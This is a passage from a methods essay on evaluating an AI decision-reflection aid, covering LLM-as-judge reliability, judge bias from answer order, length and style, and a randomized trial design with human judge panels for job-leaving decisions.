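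Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. For ratings of how acceptable the language was, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models and 0.357 between two people. If models and people had been responding to the same thing, the correlation between a model and a person should also have been about 0.36, but it was 0.207. Dividing 0.207 by 0.356 gives 0.58, an estimate of the correlation between what the models agree on and what people agree on. Adding more models of this kind would make the panel's average steadier, but could not raise its correlation with people's shared view above about 0.58. For ratings of whether an answer met checkable requirements, the same calculation gives 0.83.

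Adding models also brings in less new information than adding independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges, and adding more models could not raise that figure above 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

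Consistency isn't enough either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models that chose the better of two answers. Two almost always repeated their own verdicts but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time.

#### Style and substance

An aid can raise scores by changing how people write. If it ends each session by helping the planner draft a tidy summary of her options, reasons and risks, a judge may give her a 4 instead of a 3, even though she has learned nothing and made the same choice.

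Length is the easiest aspect of style to measure. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) trained 388 employees of the retailer Gap in different ways of working with AI and had GPT-4o-mini grade the documents they wrote. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, agreed with its grades almost perfectly (ICC = 0.92), but the researchers warn that the grades were sensitive to document length. Longer documents may have been more complete, so this sensitivity does not prove bias. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, length had almost no influence on any of the 21 models. The builders should therefore measure its influence on their own task rather than assume it is large or small.

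Researchers could test more directly whether style affects the ratings by rewriting some of the control group's statements in the style of the aid's users, without adding any reasons, and having different judges rate each version. If the rewriting raises scores as much as the aid does, the trial has probably measured style.

The choice of model can also change the measured size of an effect. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the original human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) did not give the estimate closest to 0.44, so a high correlation with human scores is not enough reason to choose a model.

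A sensible compromise is to have a model score everyone and people score a random sample from each arm. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) develops a method of this kind. Suppose the model's scores average 0.30 points higher with the aid than without it. In the sample, the model scores the aid's users 0.25 points higher than people do, and the control group 0.05 points higher. The model therefore overstates the aid's effect by 0.20 points relative to the human ratings, and the corrected effect is 0.10. The human sample limits how precise the correction can be, and the correction moves the result towards the human ratings, including any bias the raters share.

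The same work recommends looking at the distribution of scores as well as the average. An aid might leave most people's scores unchanged but reduce the share who score 1 out of 5 by ten percentage points. For a tool meant to prevent serious mistakes, that could be the most important result.

### Does low agreement make ratings useless as a target?

Judges' ratings may still be useful for testing an AI reflection aid even when the judges disagree a lot. The case against using them is that each score then depends more on who gave it than on the decision, so the scores can't show whether the aid improves decisions.

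This argument holds for single scores but not for averages, since a trial with 363 people per arm can detect a moderate effect even when a single judge's reliability is only 0.27. It would hold for averages if reliability were close to zero. For clinical accuracy, the diabetes clinicians' single-judge ICC was 0.087 (confidence interval 0.007 to 0.159). A trial using ratings like those would need about 1,100 people per arm, though given the confidence interval, the number could be anywhere from about 600 to 14,000.

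A better objection is that the judges may disagree because their values differ, and then the average might not measure anything in particular. Suppose half the judges prize security and half prize adventure. An aid that nudges people to leave their jobs raises their scores by 0.5 points with the adventurous judges and lowers them by 0.5 with the cautious ones, so the average stays the same. An aid that gets people to look at a firm's accounts before joining it might raise scores by 0.3 points with both groups, and the average would rise by the same amount. The builders should want an average that rises with improvements all the judges recognise and is unaffected by those they dispute.

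However, this depends on who is on the panel. If 70% of the judges were adventurous, the nudge to leave would raise the average rating by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2 points and look like an improvement. The builders can detect this by reporting the effect separately for each kind of judge.

Low agreement among judges is therefore a reason to avoid grading individuals and to run larger trials with a balanced panel. It matters less for training, where the main danger is a bias the judges share, which can be just as serious when they agree closely.

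### A design for the job case

The builders could recruit people who are deciding whether to leave a job and randomly assign them to use either the aid or a plain form with the same questions. Comparing the groups would show whether the AI adds anything beyond the questions themselves. Before starting, everyone would write down what matters to them and the main facts of their situation. Two days after the session, they would write up to 300 words, without the aid, on what they had decided and why.

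Judges would read these texts but not the conversation with the aid, because seeing it would reveal which arm the person was in. They would answer one main question on a scale from 1 to 5: "Given what this person wants and could have known, how well do their reasons support their decision?" They would also answer a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person checked the facts the decision depends on and whether they have a plan if it goes badly. They would not have to say whether leaving was right. At the end, they would guess which arm each person was in, to test how well the blinding had worked.

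A panel of twelve could consist of four career counsellors, four people who have left secure jobs and four who considered leaving but stayed. One randomly chosen judge from each group would read each person's texts, and every judge would read the same number of texts from each arm.

Before the trial, all twelve judges should score the same 40 people in a pilot, 20 from each arm. The builders should calculate the ICC within each arm, because a difference between the arms would otherwise count as agreement, as it did with the answers about diabetes. They should then plan the trial using the lower end of the ICC's confidence interval. If the ICC were 0.20, the average of three judges would have a reliability of 0.43, and the trial would need 229 people per arm instead of 187. It would need even more if the true effect were smaller than 0.4.

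Two months later, each judge would rescore ten of the pilot cases. If judges often contradict their own earlier scores, the builders should clarify the question or use more judges. If judges repeat their scores but still disagree with each other, the builders should ask for their reasons and check whether they interpret the question the same way.

The trial report should give the ICC for a single judge with its confidence interval, the spread of scores in each arm, the effect for each group of judges, and the share of people who scored 1 or 2. The builders should decide before the trial how large an effect would justify releasing the aid. They should also publish every score with an anonymous code for the judge, so that others can try different ways of combining the scores.

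Some measures don't need judges. A short quiz before the final statement could test whether people know their notice period, their pension terms and how many months their savings would last. The builders should also compare how many people leave their jobs in each arm. A large difference would need an explanation, though it would not prove that the aid steers people.

After six months and again after a year, the builders could ask everyone whether they still endorse their decision, given what they could have known at the time. They could also ask whether people have since learned anything that they could have found out beforehand and that would have changed their minds. One person's answer depends partly on luck, but random assignment spreads luck evenly between the arms. People may also defend whatever they chose, and an aid that made them feel more committed could make this more likely,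 so the second question may be more informative. The builders should try hard to reach everyone, because people who regret their decision may be less likely to reply.

If the judges' scores rise but people know no more about their situation and are no more likely to endorse their decisions later, the aid has probably taught them to write better statements. If the builders then train the aid on the scores, they should test the new version with different judges and keep the quiz and the later questions out of the training.
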